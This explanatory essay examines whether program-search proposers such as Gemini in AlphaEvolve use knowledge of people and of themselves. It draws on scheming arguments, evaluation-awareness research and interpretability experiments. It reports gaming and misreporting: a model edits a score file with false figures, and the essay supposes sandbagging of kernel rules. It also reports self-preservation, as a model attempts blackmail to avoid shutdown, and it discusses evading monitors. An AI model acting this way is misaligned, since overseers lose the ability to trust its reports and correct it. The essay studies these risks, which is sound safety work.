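He thought that with perhaps 20 years of serious work, researchers might learn to distinguish a model that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about humans, even if the thoughts were far beyond human ability. But he had no hope they could distinguish a model that is trying to manipulate its overseer from one that is cooperating as intended, because both would be predicting what the overseer will believe. Honest explanation, persuasion and manipulation lie on a continuum with no natural dividing line.

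His solution is to draw the line somewhere easier. Overseers would forbid all thoughts about people, even harmless ones, and let the system think about things like transistors and scanning technology. This would rule out a great deal of safe behaviour, but the permitted area would only have to exclude everything dangerous and include enough useful work to get humanity through the most dangerous period of AI development.

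Garrabrant's rough example of the tool this requires was a method for preventing a credit-scoring model from using applicants' race. Developers train a second model to guess each applicant's race from the first model's internal state, then adjust the first model until the guesses fail. He wanted a much better version of this for thoughts about humans, but admitted that nobody had a suitable measure. He thought mutual information was roughly the right idea, but it is impossible to compute in practice, and he suspected that the concept researchers need does not exist yet.

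Garrabrant and Shah agreed that reasoning about agents in general should also be forbidden. A system could work out that somebody is running it and attack them without learning that they are human. Garrabrant worried that a system might need to think about agents to do anything very powerful, in which case this approach would exclude too much to be useful.

The ideal requires every model of people in a proposer to be inactive. A hypothetical monitor could raise an alarm whenever Gemini represents anything about a person while it works on the circles. If the monitor stayed silent for 5,000 rounds and then went off, somebody should look at that round very carefully. But Gemini might guess in most rounds how programmers usually write overlap checks. The alarm would then go off in most rounds, and the overseers would be back to separating innocent thoughts about people from manipulative ones,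 which Garrabrant considers hopeless.

An optimizer with no model of people would be easier to oversee than one that has such a model but isn't using it. A purpose-built optimizer would have to develop a model of people before it could use one, and overseers would have some chance of seeing this happen. A frontier model already has a detailed one, so it could switch from reasoning about geometry to reasoning about psychology within a single edit.

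### Scheming and knowledge of one's own situation

Another argument concerns an AI's knowledge of itself rather than of people. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines scheming as performing well in training as a way of gaining power later, either for the AI itself or for other AIs. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks this is worryingly plausible. He puts the probability at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than human, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and has gone through ordinary training on long, varied real-world tasks.

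To scheme, a model needs situational awareness, because it cannot deliberately do well in training if it doesn't know what training is. It also needs a goal that extends beyond the current episode, which is the period over which training directly pushes it to perform well. And it must conclude that getting a high reward now is a good way to gain power later.

Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, describes situational awareness as a spectrum. The simple programs that control video game characters are at the bottom, since they show no sign of knowing about a world outside the game. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could generate text saying it was a language model made by OpenAI, but Cotra thought this knowledge was superficial because the model could not reliably use it to predict text about its own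 design. A dog is further along, because it may steal food only when nobody is watching. A student who knows how a professor's political views affect grades is further still.

Cotra imagines a company that trains a model called Alex, largely with human ratings, until it can do scientific research on its own. She expects Alex to end up well beyond the student. The raters will sometimes be wrong, and a model that understands this can get a higher reward by telling them what they believe instead of the truth. She calls this playing the training game. A model can do this without wanting power, but she argues that one that does it in the laboratory could try to take control once people can no longer supervise it closely.

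Carlsmith argues that until a model has situational awareness, training works against the goals that would lead to scheming. Suppose a network that learns to pack circles has also acquired the goal of using as much computing time as possible over the long run. If it doesn't know about training, it writes slow programs, and if slowness lowers its score, training changes the weights responsible. A network that understood its situation could keep its goal by writing fast programs until training was over. Carlsmith therefore suggests that developers learn to detect when situational awareness arises and test the model hard before then, including in situations designed to bring out bad behaviour.

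Cotra doubts that developers could keep a model like Alex ignorant of its situation. Many of its tasks involve helping people, who would probably tell it that it is a machine learning model because this makes it a better assistant. It also has to learn programming and machine learning, and it can read descriptions of systems like itself. She expects it to be as obvious to Alex that it is a model in training as that dropped objects fall. Censoring the most obvious evidence would leave plenty of subtler clues, and removing all of them would make the model far less valuable. Her argument is about a system that can do research in nearly every field. AlphaTensor encountered none of this evidence. A code proposer is an intermediate case, since it needs to be good at programming but doesn't need to help people with their emails.

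This approach rules out scheming only if situational awareness is absent throughout training, not just inactive in a particular run. A proposer cannot become a schemer during a circle-packing run, because its weights are frozen. If it is one, it became one while Google was training it. A schemer with nothing to gain from a bad packing would also pack the circles as well as it could, and its self-model might never become active, so an uneventful run is very little evidence that the proposer is not a schemer.

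An inactive self-model still has some safety value. A schemer has to notice when it has an opportunity, and Carlsmith counts this extra reasoning as a disadvantage of scheming. A schemer cannot recognise an opportunity while its self-model is inactive.

Keeping an optimizer ignorant of itself would not protect people if the optimizer learned the wrong goal. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that is rewarded for collecting gold coins and learns to want gold things in general, because coins were the only gold things in training. If it is later placed near gold cupcakes that are easier to reach than coins, it goes for the cupcakes. It doesn't need to know it is an AI to do this. He adds that models that are not playing the training game can also end up with goals that give them reasons to seek power and deceive people.

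### Shah's case for human oversight

Shah agreed with Garrabrant that it would be better to use AI for physics and engineering than for sales and marketing, where a system gets better at its job by learning how to influence people. But he disagreed that the feedback used to train a system must also be free of people. He proposed rating how much a system models humans on a scale from 0 to 10, and argued that the rating depends mainly on what its developers want it to do, so a system that designs transistors will mostly learn about transistors even if people supervise it.

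Garrabrant replied that it depends on what people supervise. If they judge only results, a physics system may learn little about them. But if they also judge how the system reached its results, they will reveal a lot about how humans think, whatever the task is. Shah accepted this for physics. He guessed that feedback on the reasoning might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, a figure he said he had made up, but give a sales system only about 1% more, because it would be learning about people anyway.

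By Shah's criterion, AlphaEvolve's search is near the bottom of the scale, because the task is geometry or matrix multiplication and the feedback is a score for the result. But the proposer was first trained to predict human text, a task that must be near the top. Shah's point about transistors holds for a system that learns its skills from the transistor task, but a frontier proposer has learned most of its skills before it is given the task.

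Shah accepted human models mainly because he thought human oversight could make AI much safer. Developers can look for signs of deception in a network's internal concepts, train it on situations where it is likely to misbehave, and examine what it would have done under other circumstances. If they also give it feedback on its reasoning, it will learn about them, which Shah considered an acceptable downside. He was far more optimistic about such methods than Garrabrant was. He thought a plan relying on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work as one relying on an AI scientist without human models.

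Garrabrant was pessimistic about every plan, including the one without human models, but he argued that the plans had different risks. A system that models humans might learn to manipulate the people who oversee it, while a system that doesn't might develop its reasoning with so little guidance that nobody understands it. He could not tell which risk was worse, so he wanted researchers to work on both plans.

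A system that knows little about people may also be less useful. In an earlier reply to the essay, Shah pointed out that a system could behave in an enormous number of ways, and that it takes information to pick out the behaviour people want. Each bit of information cuts the possibilities in half. The most useful systems will be those that can collect the most bits about what people want, and by then they will understand people very well. Program search avoids this problem for some tasks. In circle packing, the user puts the necessary bits into the evaluator, so the optimizer doesn't have to work out what the user wants. This works only when the user can write the whole goal as code.

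Shah's last objection concerns systems far more capable than any human. He mostly accepted that a moderately superhuman AI scientist would be safer if it knew nothing about people, because it could not turn against them successfully without predicting what they would do. But a system with goals will probably seek more resources, which gives it a reason to learn about the outside world, including people, and a sufficiently capable system could learn about them very quickly. At that level of capability, Shah was much more afraid of the ignorant system than of one that people had trained, under close supervision, to try to help them.

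Garrabrant imagined using an ignorant system temporarily, to reach a point where safer methods become possible. In his example, which he called silly, the system would work out how to turn Jupiter into a computer and how to scan human brains, so that a huge number of simulated people could work on the harder questions. Human values would have to enter at that stage.

If Shah is right, a system's ignorance of people stops protecting them once the system is capable enough to learn about them and has some way to gather information. AlphaTensor's inputs give it almost no way to do so, while a frontier model that proposes code already knows about people.

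## Does a code-optimization task really never call on knowledge of people or of the model itself?

Even on problems that seem unrelated to people, such as circle packing and matrix multiplication, a frontier model could draw on its knowledge of people and of itself. The model always receives the problem in a prompt written by people, software and sometimes other language models, and any part of that text could lead it to use that knowledge.

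This question requires distinguishing three kinds of knowledge. The first is technical knowledge, such as how to train a neural network, which people wrote down but which is not about them. The second is knowledge of what particular people want, such as a shopkeeper's preference for spare stock over empty shelves. The third is knowledge of the model's own situation, for example that it is a language model inside a program search and that some code will score its output.

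### What the proposer reads

Novikov and colleagues give an example prompt from a run that improves an image classifier. It opens with "Act as an expert software developer" and an instruction to keep improving the code. It then lists earlier programs that did well, with their scores, followed by the current program, which labels 86.2% of images correctly. The prompt ends with rules for the format of edits and a request for a new idea "inspired by your expert knowledge of optimization and machine learning". In the example reply, the model increases the network's main blocks from three to six and replaces the training method, Adam, with AdamW, a variant that keeps the weights small.

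Users can add to this prompt in several ways:

- They can supply instructions, equations, code and research papers.
- They can write several versions of a passage, and the software picks one at random each time to make the edits more varied.
- They can include the output of earlier programs as well as the scores.
- They can have a language model write further instructions for the proposer. These "meta prompts" evolve in a database of their own, much as the programs do.

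The commercial version puts the user's background material into every prompt. Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration* recommends including the reasons for each constraint, approaches that have worked before, and explicit instructions about what not to do. Later prompts can also include short written comments from the evaluator, for example that a program has become 3% slower on a large dataset. Google varies its own core instructions from round to round, so a user never writes the whole prompt.

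Novikov and colleagues compared their full system with versions that each lacked one component, on matrix multiplication and on a problem about how many equal spheres can touch a central one. On both tasks, the search did significantly worse without problem-specific context in the prompt. But they removed all of that context at once, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of technical facts from the benefit of information about what the researchers wanted.

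### Technical knowledge from human text

Program search uses technical knowledge. The AdamW edit follows standard machine learning advice, and Google Cloud tells customers to leave out documentation for common programming libraries because the model has already learned them.

This can make it hard to tell what a search has discovered. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote a laboratory at Old Dominion University that used AlphaEvolve to look for programs that reproduce how death rates change with age. After about 500 evaluations, the search found the Kannisto model, which researchers had published in the 1990s. The laboratory calls this a rediscovery made without prior knowledge of that literature. The prompt may well have left the literature out, but Gemini's training text very likely included the Kannisto model, so the result could be recall. AlphaTensor's rediscovery of Strassen's method is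 better evidence of discovery because AlphaTensor never trained on text.

One could object that a language model's technical knowledge is already a human model. The model learned to program by predicting what programmers write, and the first line of the prompt, "Act as an expert software developer", has it predict what such a person would write next. If a human model is anything that predicts what people do, that line calls on one.

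That is true, but it matters little for most of the safety arguments. Knowing that experts prefer AdamW does not help a model predict whether a particular user will read the code, or what would persuade them that it is safe. The overlap between knowledge of code and knowledge of people matters more when a programmer with ordinary habits wrote the code, because the knowledge that helps a proposer write a check for overlapping circles also helps it guess how someone else wrote theirs.

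### What a task reveals about the people who set it

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argue that even seemingly independent tasks reveal a little about the human motivations behind them. In their example of designing a transit system, the task is hard to specify without modelling people at all, because the system is for people to use. An abstract puzzle reveals something about its designer, especially if the designer has adjusted it to stand in for a problem people care about.

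A hospital could turn its staffing problem into a puzzle about filling a grid with numbers, where no more than five cells in a row may be filled and columns 6, 7, 13 and 14 count double. A network trained only on this puzzle could become very good at it without learning anything about nurses. A frontier model could recognise the grid as a staff rota in which weekends cost more. Both systems get the same clues, but using them requires prior knowledge of working weeks.

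If the evaluator scores everything the hospital cares about, recognising the rota can only help the proposer find a high-scoring program sooner. But if the hospital forgot to mention that nurses hate a single day off between night shifts, the proposer could choose, among programs with equal scores, one that avoids such gaps. Kumar and Garrabrant expect developers to want this benefit. Explicit objectives usually omit things people care about, so developers are drawn to vaguer instructions that leave the machine to work out what they mean. It is hard to see how a machine could do that without modelling humans.

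Google Cloud's advice to explain the reasons for constraints has the same effect on a small scale. If a user limits a program's response time to 200 milliseconds and explains that customers abandon slow pages, the proposer has a fact about people that it can apply to cases the limit does not cover.

The code that starts a search also contains clues about its author. In the classifier example, a comment mentions jaxline, a library that Google DeepMind released for running experiments. A model that knows this could infer that the code probably came from its own developer. The starting program also passes on its author's ideas about the problem. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) applied program search to computer systems and, on one problem, got better results from a simple starting program than from a stronger one, which restricted the search.

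They also found that hints from a person were especially useful when a search got stuck. In one case, they thought a hint could have kept the search from wasting rounds on "extreme" replication strategies. A proposer that reads a warning against extreme replication has to work out what the person would count as extreme, so even a crude model of what that person means would help it.

Even expert advice about geometry can contain information about the system it was written for. ShinkaEvolve is another program-search system, and its developers wrote a detailed prompt for circle packing. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tested that prompt with two simpler search methods. The methods reached total radii of 2.626 and 2.621, both worse than the same methods had managed with no domain knowledge in the prompt. Without the advice, ShinkaEvolve itself found its best packing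 in only one of three runs. The paper speculates that the developers watched ShinkaEvolve make mistakes and wrote instructions to prevent them. If so, the prompt contains information about the weaknesses of one particular system, and a proposer can act on it without recognising what it is.

### Circles, sales forecasts and factory planners

People's wishes enter pure mathematics mainly through the choice and wording of the problem. External mathematicians, including Terence Tao, suggested most of the open problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries and advised on how to formulate them. Once a problem is formulated, people's wishes do not affect the answer, such as whether 593 spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. Novikov and colleagues did ask the proposer, in words, for matrix multiplication methods with nearly whole numbers, but they had a technical reason. The evaluator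 rounds the numbers to make sure that a method is exact, and rounding introduces less error when they are nearly whole.

Commercial tasks are different because they depend on what a company wants. The retailer Coolblue used AlphaEvolve to improve its forecasts of sales over the next 28 days, and Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote the company as saying that 200 rounds cut the forecasting error by over 5%. The evaluator penalises forecasts that are too low because Coolblue does not want to run out of stock, but the proposer can receive this preference entirely as a number.

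Suppose that forecasting one sale too few costs k points and forecasting one too many costs 1 point. The forecast with the lowest expected cost is the level that sales will stay below with probability

k ÷ (k + 1)

With k = 3, this forecast is the level that sales stay below 75% of the time. A proposer with no knowledge of shops could find it from the scores alone, though knowledge of why retailers dislike empty shelves might lead it there sooner. Knowledge that customers buy more before holidays would also help it predict the sales themselves, because it could suggest a holiday feature without searching for one.

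In some tasks, the finished program is itself a model of people. *How BASF manages thousands of supply chain decisions with AlphaEvolve’s agentic algorithms* (Priese and Nawalgaria, 2026) describes a simulation of the supply chain of BASF's agricultural business, where planners make thousands of local decisions a day. The evaluator compared each program's stock levels and production decisions with three years of BASF's records. The companies report that accuracy improved by more than 80% over the starting program. The evolved program groups production into larger batches, as the planners do, and keeps extra stock for volatile and seasonal products. According to a BASF vice president, the company can now map its supply network, copy the human decisions that run it, and use the result to optimise its stock levels.

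The BASF program predicts what people do because the evaluator rewards accurate predictions. An optimizer with no prior knowledge of people could in principle have produced it by trying rules until some matched the records. It would have learned about people through its objective, as AlphaTensor learned about its chip. A frontier model contributes good guesses about which rules a planner might follow.

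Web and document search is a similar case. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) evolves programs that rank documents for biology queries. The evaluator compares each ranking with hidden labels that mark the relevant documents, and gives less credit for a relevant document further down the list. If a query has one relevant document, the score is

1 ÷ log₂(position + 1)

so first place earns 1 and third place earns 0.5. The proposer therefore has to guess what someone who types a given query is looking for. The programs may also call a language model while they run, so a finished program can use that model's knowledge of people even if its own code contains none.

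### Text and grades from other language models

Models also write some of what the proposer reads. In *EvoX* (2026), a small language model reads the problem description at the start and writes separate prompts for different kinds of edit. In *ContextEvolve* (2026), one agent summarises each new program, another suggests directions, and a third chooses which earlier programs to show.

The wording of these helper prompts strongly affected ContextEvolve's results on balancing work between machines. When the researchers told the summariser to report only what was new in each program, performance fell by more than 12.6%, and the search found its key idea in round 87 instead of round 49. When they told the second agent to give specific steps instead of general directions, performance fell by 32.7%. They attribute this drop to detailed instructions committing the search to a few possible edits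 too early.

Being able to predict how a reader will respond helps a model write good instructions, and here the reader is another language model, possibly a copy of the writer. This is the closest ordinary program search comes to rewarding self-knowledge. But AlphaEvolve evolves its meta prompts, so trial and error could favour good instructions even if the model that wrote them could not predict their effects.

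AlphaEvolve's users can add grades from a second language model for qualities such as simplicity, which brings human taste in more directly. The proposer sees each program's grades and has to predict what would raise a low one for simplicity. Because the grade reflects what the grading model learned from people about simple code, a model of human taste becomes useful, whereas arithmetic would be enough if the grade were a line count. If the same model does both jobs, the proposer's own assessment of its code is also a good guide to the grade.

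Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* now tells customers to calculate scores with fixed code rather than a language model. For readability, the company suggests measures such as the number of independent paths through a program. A proposer can raise such a score without knowing what anybody finds readable, but the score captures less of what people mean by readability.

### What the prompt reveals about the proposer's own situation

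AlphaEvolve's example prompt contains very little about the model that reads it, and the role it assigns the model, software developer, is not its real one. The scores and the words "we found" suggest that somebody is running a series of experiments, but a person could do the work from nearly the same text without wondering who else was involved.

*AgenticEvolve* (2026) uses agents that run their own experiments before submitting a program, and its prompt is far more explicit. The prompt tells the model that it is "the engine of an evolutionary program search", that a formal evaluator will score its work, and that several searches are running in parallel. It adds that each execution starts in a fresh directory and that only two files carry information from one execution to the next.

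The proposer needs this last fact, because any intermediate results it saved in a third file would be gone when it ran its next experiment. So it uses knowledge of its own situation, but only of its working arrangements, not of who trained it or whether the present run is part of training. A model trained only on code could follow the same instructions, but a frontier model could also connect them with what it has read about program search and AI companies, and infer much more than the prompt contains.

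Warnings against cheating also give the proposer information about its situation. The biology-search prompt states that the correct labels are hidden and forbids programs from reading them or importing the evaluator. This reveals that the researchers worry about a program reaching the answers. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends keeping the scoring code in a file the model cannot see, but says users can add a statement that solutions that break a constraint are invalid regardless of score. Such a statement reveals that the program will be scored and some of what the user would count as cheating, without revealing how the scoring works.

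### When Gemini speeds up Gemini's training

The most obvious candidate for a task that calls on self-knowledge is one where the proposer works on itself. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, with Gemini as the proposer, to speed up a program used to train Gemini.

Training a large language model involves multiplying enormous matrices. The program that does this on a chip, called a kernel, splits each matrix into tiles, and the tile size affects how the chip divides its time between calculating and moving data. Engineers either searched for good sizes again whenever the matrix shapes changed, or spent months writing a rule to choose them. AlphaEvolve evolved such a rule. The evaluator ran the kernel on real TPUs, Google's AI chips, and timed it. The researchers collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, used half in the search, and kept the other half to test whether the rule worked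 on new shapes.

The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule that experts had designed, and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. The two figures together give a rough idea of how much of the training the kernel accounts for. If a part that takes up a fraction f of the total time becomes s times as fast, the total time falls by

f × (1 − 1/s)

If "23% faster" means 1.23 times the speed, a 1% saving in total training time implies that the kernel took up roughly 5% of that time. AlphaEvolve did not redesign Gemini's training as a whole.

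The proposer did not need the information that the kernel was for Gemini, because the measured time would have been the same if the matrices had come from a weather forecast. The difficulties that Novikov and colleagues list are all technical, including the chip's preferred matrix shapes, its memory capacity and the details of the compiler. Older automatic searches could find good tile sizes without any information about language models. Researchers could test whether the information matters by removing every mention of Gemini from the prompt and the code, rerunning the search several times, and comparing the kernels' speeds.

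"Itself" is also slightly misleading. The Gemini models that proposed the rules were already trained, so the faster kernel could only shorten later training. It did not change what a new model learns, because the choice of tiles does not alter the multiplication. According to The Decoder's *AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's new AI system that autonomously creates better algorithms*, the company said that it could take a more direct route by distilling AlphaEvolve's progress back into the underlying models, so that a later proposer would have some of the results in its weights.

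Self-knowledge could still matter to a proposer that cared about the result. A model that wanted to delay its successors could submit mediocre tiling rules, but only if it knew that the kernel was used to train AI models. The evaluator would measure the rules' speed but not detect why they were slow. The 23% improvement shows that Gemini did not hold back enough to prevent a large gain, but it may still have held back somewhat, since nobody knows the best possible speed.

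Other tasks call on knowledge of language models. One example in Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* tunes the training settings of Gemma, a smaller family of Google language models. Gemini's knowledge of how to train such models is technical, but much of it also applies to Gemini itself, so it is hard to separate technical knowledge from a self-model here. In a May 2026 review of AlphaEvolve's uses, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve team also mentions "critical safety mitigations for frontier AI models". If such a mitigation has to catch a misbehaving model, knowing how a model like itself might evade it would help the proposer either design a better mitigation or leave a gap in it.

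## Does knowledge that no prompt asks for still affect what a model does?

A circle-packing prompt does not require the proposer to consider whether the task is a test, who will read the code, or what kind of system the proposer is. Experiments show that frontier models sometimes represent such facts while working on something else. How much this changes their behaviour depends mostly on whether people are only prompting the models or also training them.

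Prompting a model does not change its weights, and AlphaEvolve's proposer stays frozen in this way during a run. Researchers have measured real but mostly modest effects in frozen models. Training a model on coding tasks can have much larger effects, and can even change how the model treats people in conversations unrelated to code. Every frozen proposer was trained first, so both kinds of evidence are relevant to program search.

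### Recognising a test

Most of the measurements concern evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that its task is a test. Safety researchers worry about it because a model could behave well in tests and differently in real use.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues reported that language models can often tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) builds on their method. A model reads a transcript of an AI at work and answers a question about whether it came from an evaluation or from real use. The benchmark repeats this with many transcripts and several questions, and combines the answers into a probability. Its developers record new evaluation transcripts for each model they test, so the transcripts show that model's own behaviour.

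The collection contains 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment. Short chats make up 315 of the evaluation transcripts and 188 of the deployment transcripts. The rest are agentic coding sessions, in which the model takes actions as well as writing text. A model that called every chat a test and every coding session real would be right about 460 transcripts, or 62%, from the format alone. Separate scores for chats and coding sessions are therefore more informative than a single total.

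The benchmark measures stored knowledge because it ends by prompting the model for that knowledge. A model could answer correctly without having represented the answer during the task. To find out what knowledge comes up unprompted, researchers have to examine what a model writes or computes when nobody has mentioned testing.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes experiments of this kind with simulated tasks. The researchers chose 13 sets of instructions that reliably led models to remark that they were in a test, and a second model, GPT-5.4, checked each message for such a remark. Because the instructions were chosen for this effect, they provide little evidence of how often models make such remarks in ordinary work. None of the remarks the researchers found was about the user being an AI in disguise, so they concentrated on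 whether the results of the model's tool calls looked real. In a program search, the evaluator actually runs the programs, so the results are real and one common reason for suspicion is missing.

Developers also report on evaluation awareness in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described the rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded as "significant, and not always verbalized". Of the two, reasoning about being graded is closer to program search, where the proposer sees the scores of earlier programs in its prompt.

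For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared what the model wrote with evidence from its internal computation. *Evaluation Awareness*, Hugo Bowne-Anderson's digest of that system card, gives the results for individual turns in behavioural tests:

| Result | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No awareness detected | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal evidence | 9.4% |
| Internal evidence only | 6.5% |
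| Written remark only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

Reading only the model's text would have missed most of the turns with clear evidence of awareness. The internal method also missed many, since the model mentioned a test in 1.1% of turns and the method found matching evidence in only 0.3%. The method found awareness in at least one turn of about 29% of transcripts, a much higher rate because each transcript can have many turns. A program search can run for thousands of rounds, so knowledge that is rarely active in any one round could still become active many times in a run.

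### Describing an activation in words

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every word or part of a word. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains a method for turning these numbers into sentences. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation, and another copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, so a good description has to contain information about what the model was representing.

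The researchers applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6. When they tested whether the model would do something destructive while coding, such as deleting important files, they found signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned a test. They found such signs on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

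SWE-bench Verified resembles program search because its prompts are about code, not the model or its users. Some of the descriptions named the benchmark. Packing 26 circles has also become a standard test for program-search systems, so a proposer could recognise it in the same way.

These percentages are better for comparing tasks than for estimating how often a model is aware of a test. The researchers sampled 50 points in each transcript and counted the model as aware if the description of any point mentioned an evaluation. If one description in a thousand mentioned an evaluation by mistake, this rule would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. Descriptions can also contain invented details, such as phrases that never appeared in the text. Even so, the same rule gave very different rates for a coding benchmark and for ordinary conversations, which random errors alone can't easily explain.

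### Words that a model could say but doesn't

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a way to look inside a model that takes fewer resources. The lens lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The paper also tests whether what the lens finds affects the model's output.

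For each layer, they measure how a small change to the activation h would change the activation in the final layer, both at the same word and at later ones. They average this over a thousand prompts to get a table of numbers J:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

To read a particular activation, they multiply it by J and then by W, the table that the model itself uses to turn its final activation into a score for each word:

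scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The words with the highest scores are the readout. Averaging over many prompts picks out words that the activation would make the model output in general, even if the current task gives it no reason to output them.

One prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" is not in the prompt or the answer, but it appears in the lens readout from the middle layers. Replacing the "spider" component of the activation with the "ant" component changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar two-step questions, such swaps produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The lens therefore finds at least some representations that the model uses.

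Other researchers can run the same kind of test. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. This checks that the tool works outside Anthropic, but it doesn't check most of the paper's findings.

### The case for inactivity

A model can hold only a limited number of these words at once. Gurnee and colleagues call the part of the model's activity that the lens can read the J-space. They estimate that it typically contains about 25 words at a time and accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. When they gave a model long lists of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of the listed words at any point. When a list changed from animals to colours, the first colour displaced most of the animals. A proposer that reads several pages of geometry and Python may therefore have little room left for words related to Google.

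Much of a model's work doesn't depend on the J-space. After the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space components at each word, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage. It did much worse at translation and at questions that require an unstated intermediate step. Anthropic says the model still interacted normally but lost its higher-order abilities.

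Knowledge can also appear in the readout without affecting the output. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the readout during all three tasks, but it made a difference only when the model had to name the language or reason from it.

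A proposer's knowledge of people could likewise be present but unused, so finding "Google" in a readout taken during circle packing would not show that this knowledge had affected the program.

An empty readout is equally inconclusive, because the lens can miss information the model is using. In another experiment, the model continued a passage whose lines all broke at about the same width. It broke its own lines in the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but numbers appeared in the readout only when the researchers asked it how long the line was. Gurnee and colleagues also say they cannot predict whether a given task will use the J-space, and they expect that a sufficiently practised bad behaviour might bypass it.

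Telling a model to disregard something may have the opposite effect. When researchers asked models to copy a sentence and ignore a particular concept, the concept appeared in the readout more often than when they gave no instruction, though less often than when they asked the models to think about it. Mentioning a concept could be almost as effective as asking for it. A user who writes "do not consider who will review this code" may therefore bring the reviewer into the proposer's computation. Leaving reviewers out of the prompt would probably work better.

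### A self-model at the start of every answer

A chat model may represent itself as an AI even when the task has nothing to do with AI. Gurnee and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit the biases of automated graders while hiding that aim. At the start of its answers, words such as "AI", "assistant", "chat" and "bot" dominated the readout whatever the prompt was, including neutral questions such as 17 times 23.

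Under the strict version of the safety ideal, in which a system's self-model must stay inactive, a model like this fails before it has written anything. But a representation of "assistant" is a very small part of a self-model. It doesn't include knowledge that developers are running a test or that the model's next version depends on the result. The experiment also didn't show that this representation affects the arithmetic. Scheming would require much more information.

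These representations of the assistant's own perspective come largely from post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that predicts text into an assistant. The researchers gave versions of a model from before and after post-training a message from someone who had taken Tylenol for pain. When the dose was 8,000 mg, the assistant's readout contained "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" while it was still reading about the person's pain, before it reached the question. The earlier version's readout contained "pain", "now" and "feels", whatever the dose. Only the assistant had begun to assess the person's situation at that point, although both versions had learned from human text.

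### When awareness of a test changes behaviour

The clearest evidence that unrequested knowledge can affect a frozen model comes from a blackmail test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that day. The prompt did not say the scenario was fictional, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the model's J-space early on.

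Gurnee and colleagues removed a set of such components, including those for words like "test", "simulation" and "benchmark", and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The model wrote that it was in a test in 71% of runs before the change and 3% after. It attempted blackmail in none of the 180 unmodified runs and 13 (7%) of the 180 modified ones. Its recognition of the test was one reason it had behaved well.

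In most of the modified runs the model still refused, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. The experiment also involves a person with a secret and a model with a reason to use it, so it is a poor guide to how often the same thing would happen in circle packing. It does show that knowledge nobody asked for can determine what a model does when the task makes that knowledge relevant to the choice.

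Anthropic ran a broader version of this experiment on Opus 4.6, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Suppressing the model's representations of evaluation modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, and had limited effects on other tests. Anthropic suggested two explanations. The model may behave worse when it does not think it is being tested, or considering whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse. In the second case, the model would have the same protection in real use, and suppressing the representations would remove something useful.

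Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour. Anthropic still considered the trend worth watching. These results are the best support for the view that a frozen model's extra knowledge usually makes little difference, although Anthropic was testing its own models, and mainly for misconduct. We can't infer from a small effect on harmful requests whether the same knowledge would change which of two equally good algorithms a proposer suggests.

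*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar causal connection in open models. When researchers shifted the activations of several models towards the pattern associated with tests, two Olmo3 models and Qwen3-8B more often wrote about being tested. The size of the effect varied considerably between models, and very large shifts damaged their general performance, which made the results harder to interpret. The experiments measured what the models wrote about their situation, so they do not show that the models also did their tasks differently.

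### Measurements during coding and optimisation

Some audits of Opus 4.6 used tasks close to what a proposer does. In one, the model was asked to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file containing the score. The Jacobian lens picked up "manipulation" as the model typed the false figures and "realistic" as it decided to make the edit. Gurnee and colleagues think "realistic" probably reflects an intention to make the numbers plausible. Plausibility depends on what a reader would believe, so a model of humans was probably active even though the task didn't ask for one. They chose this example because it was revealing, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

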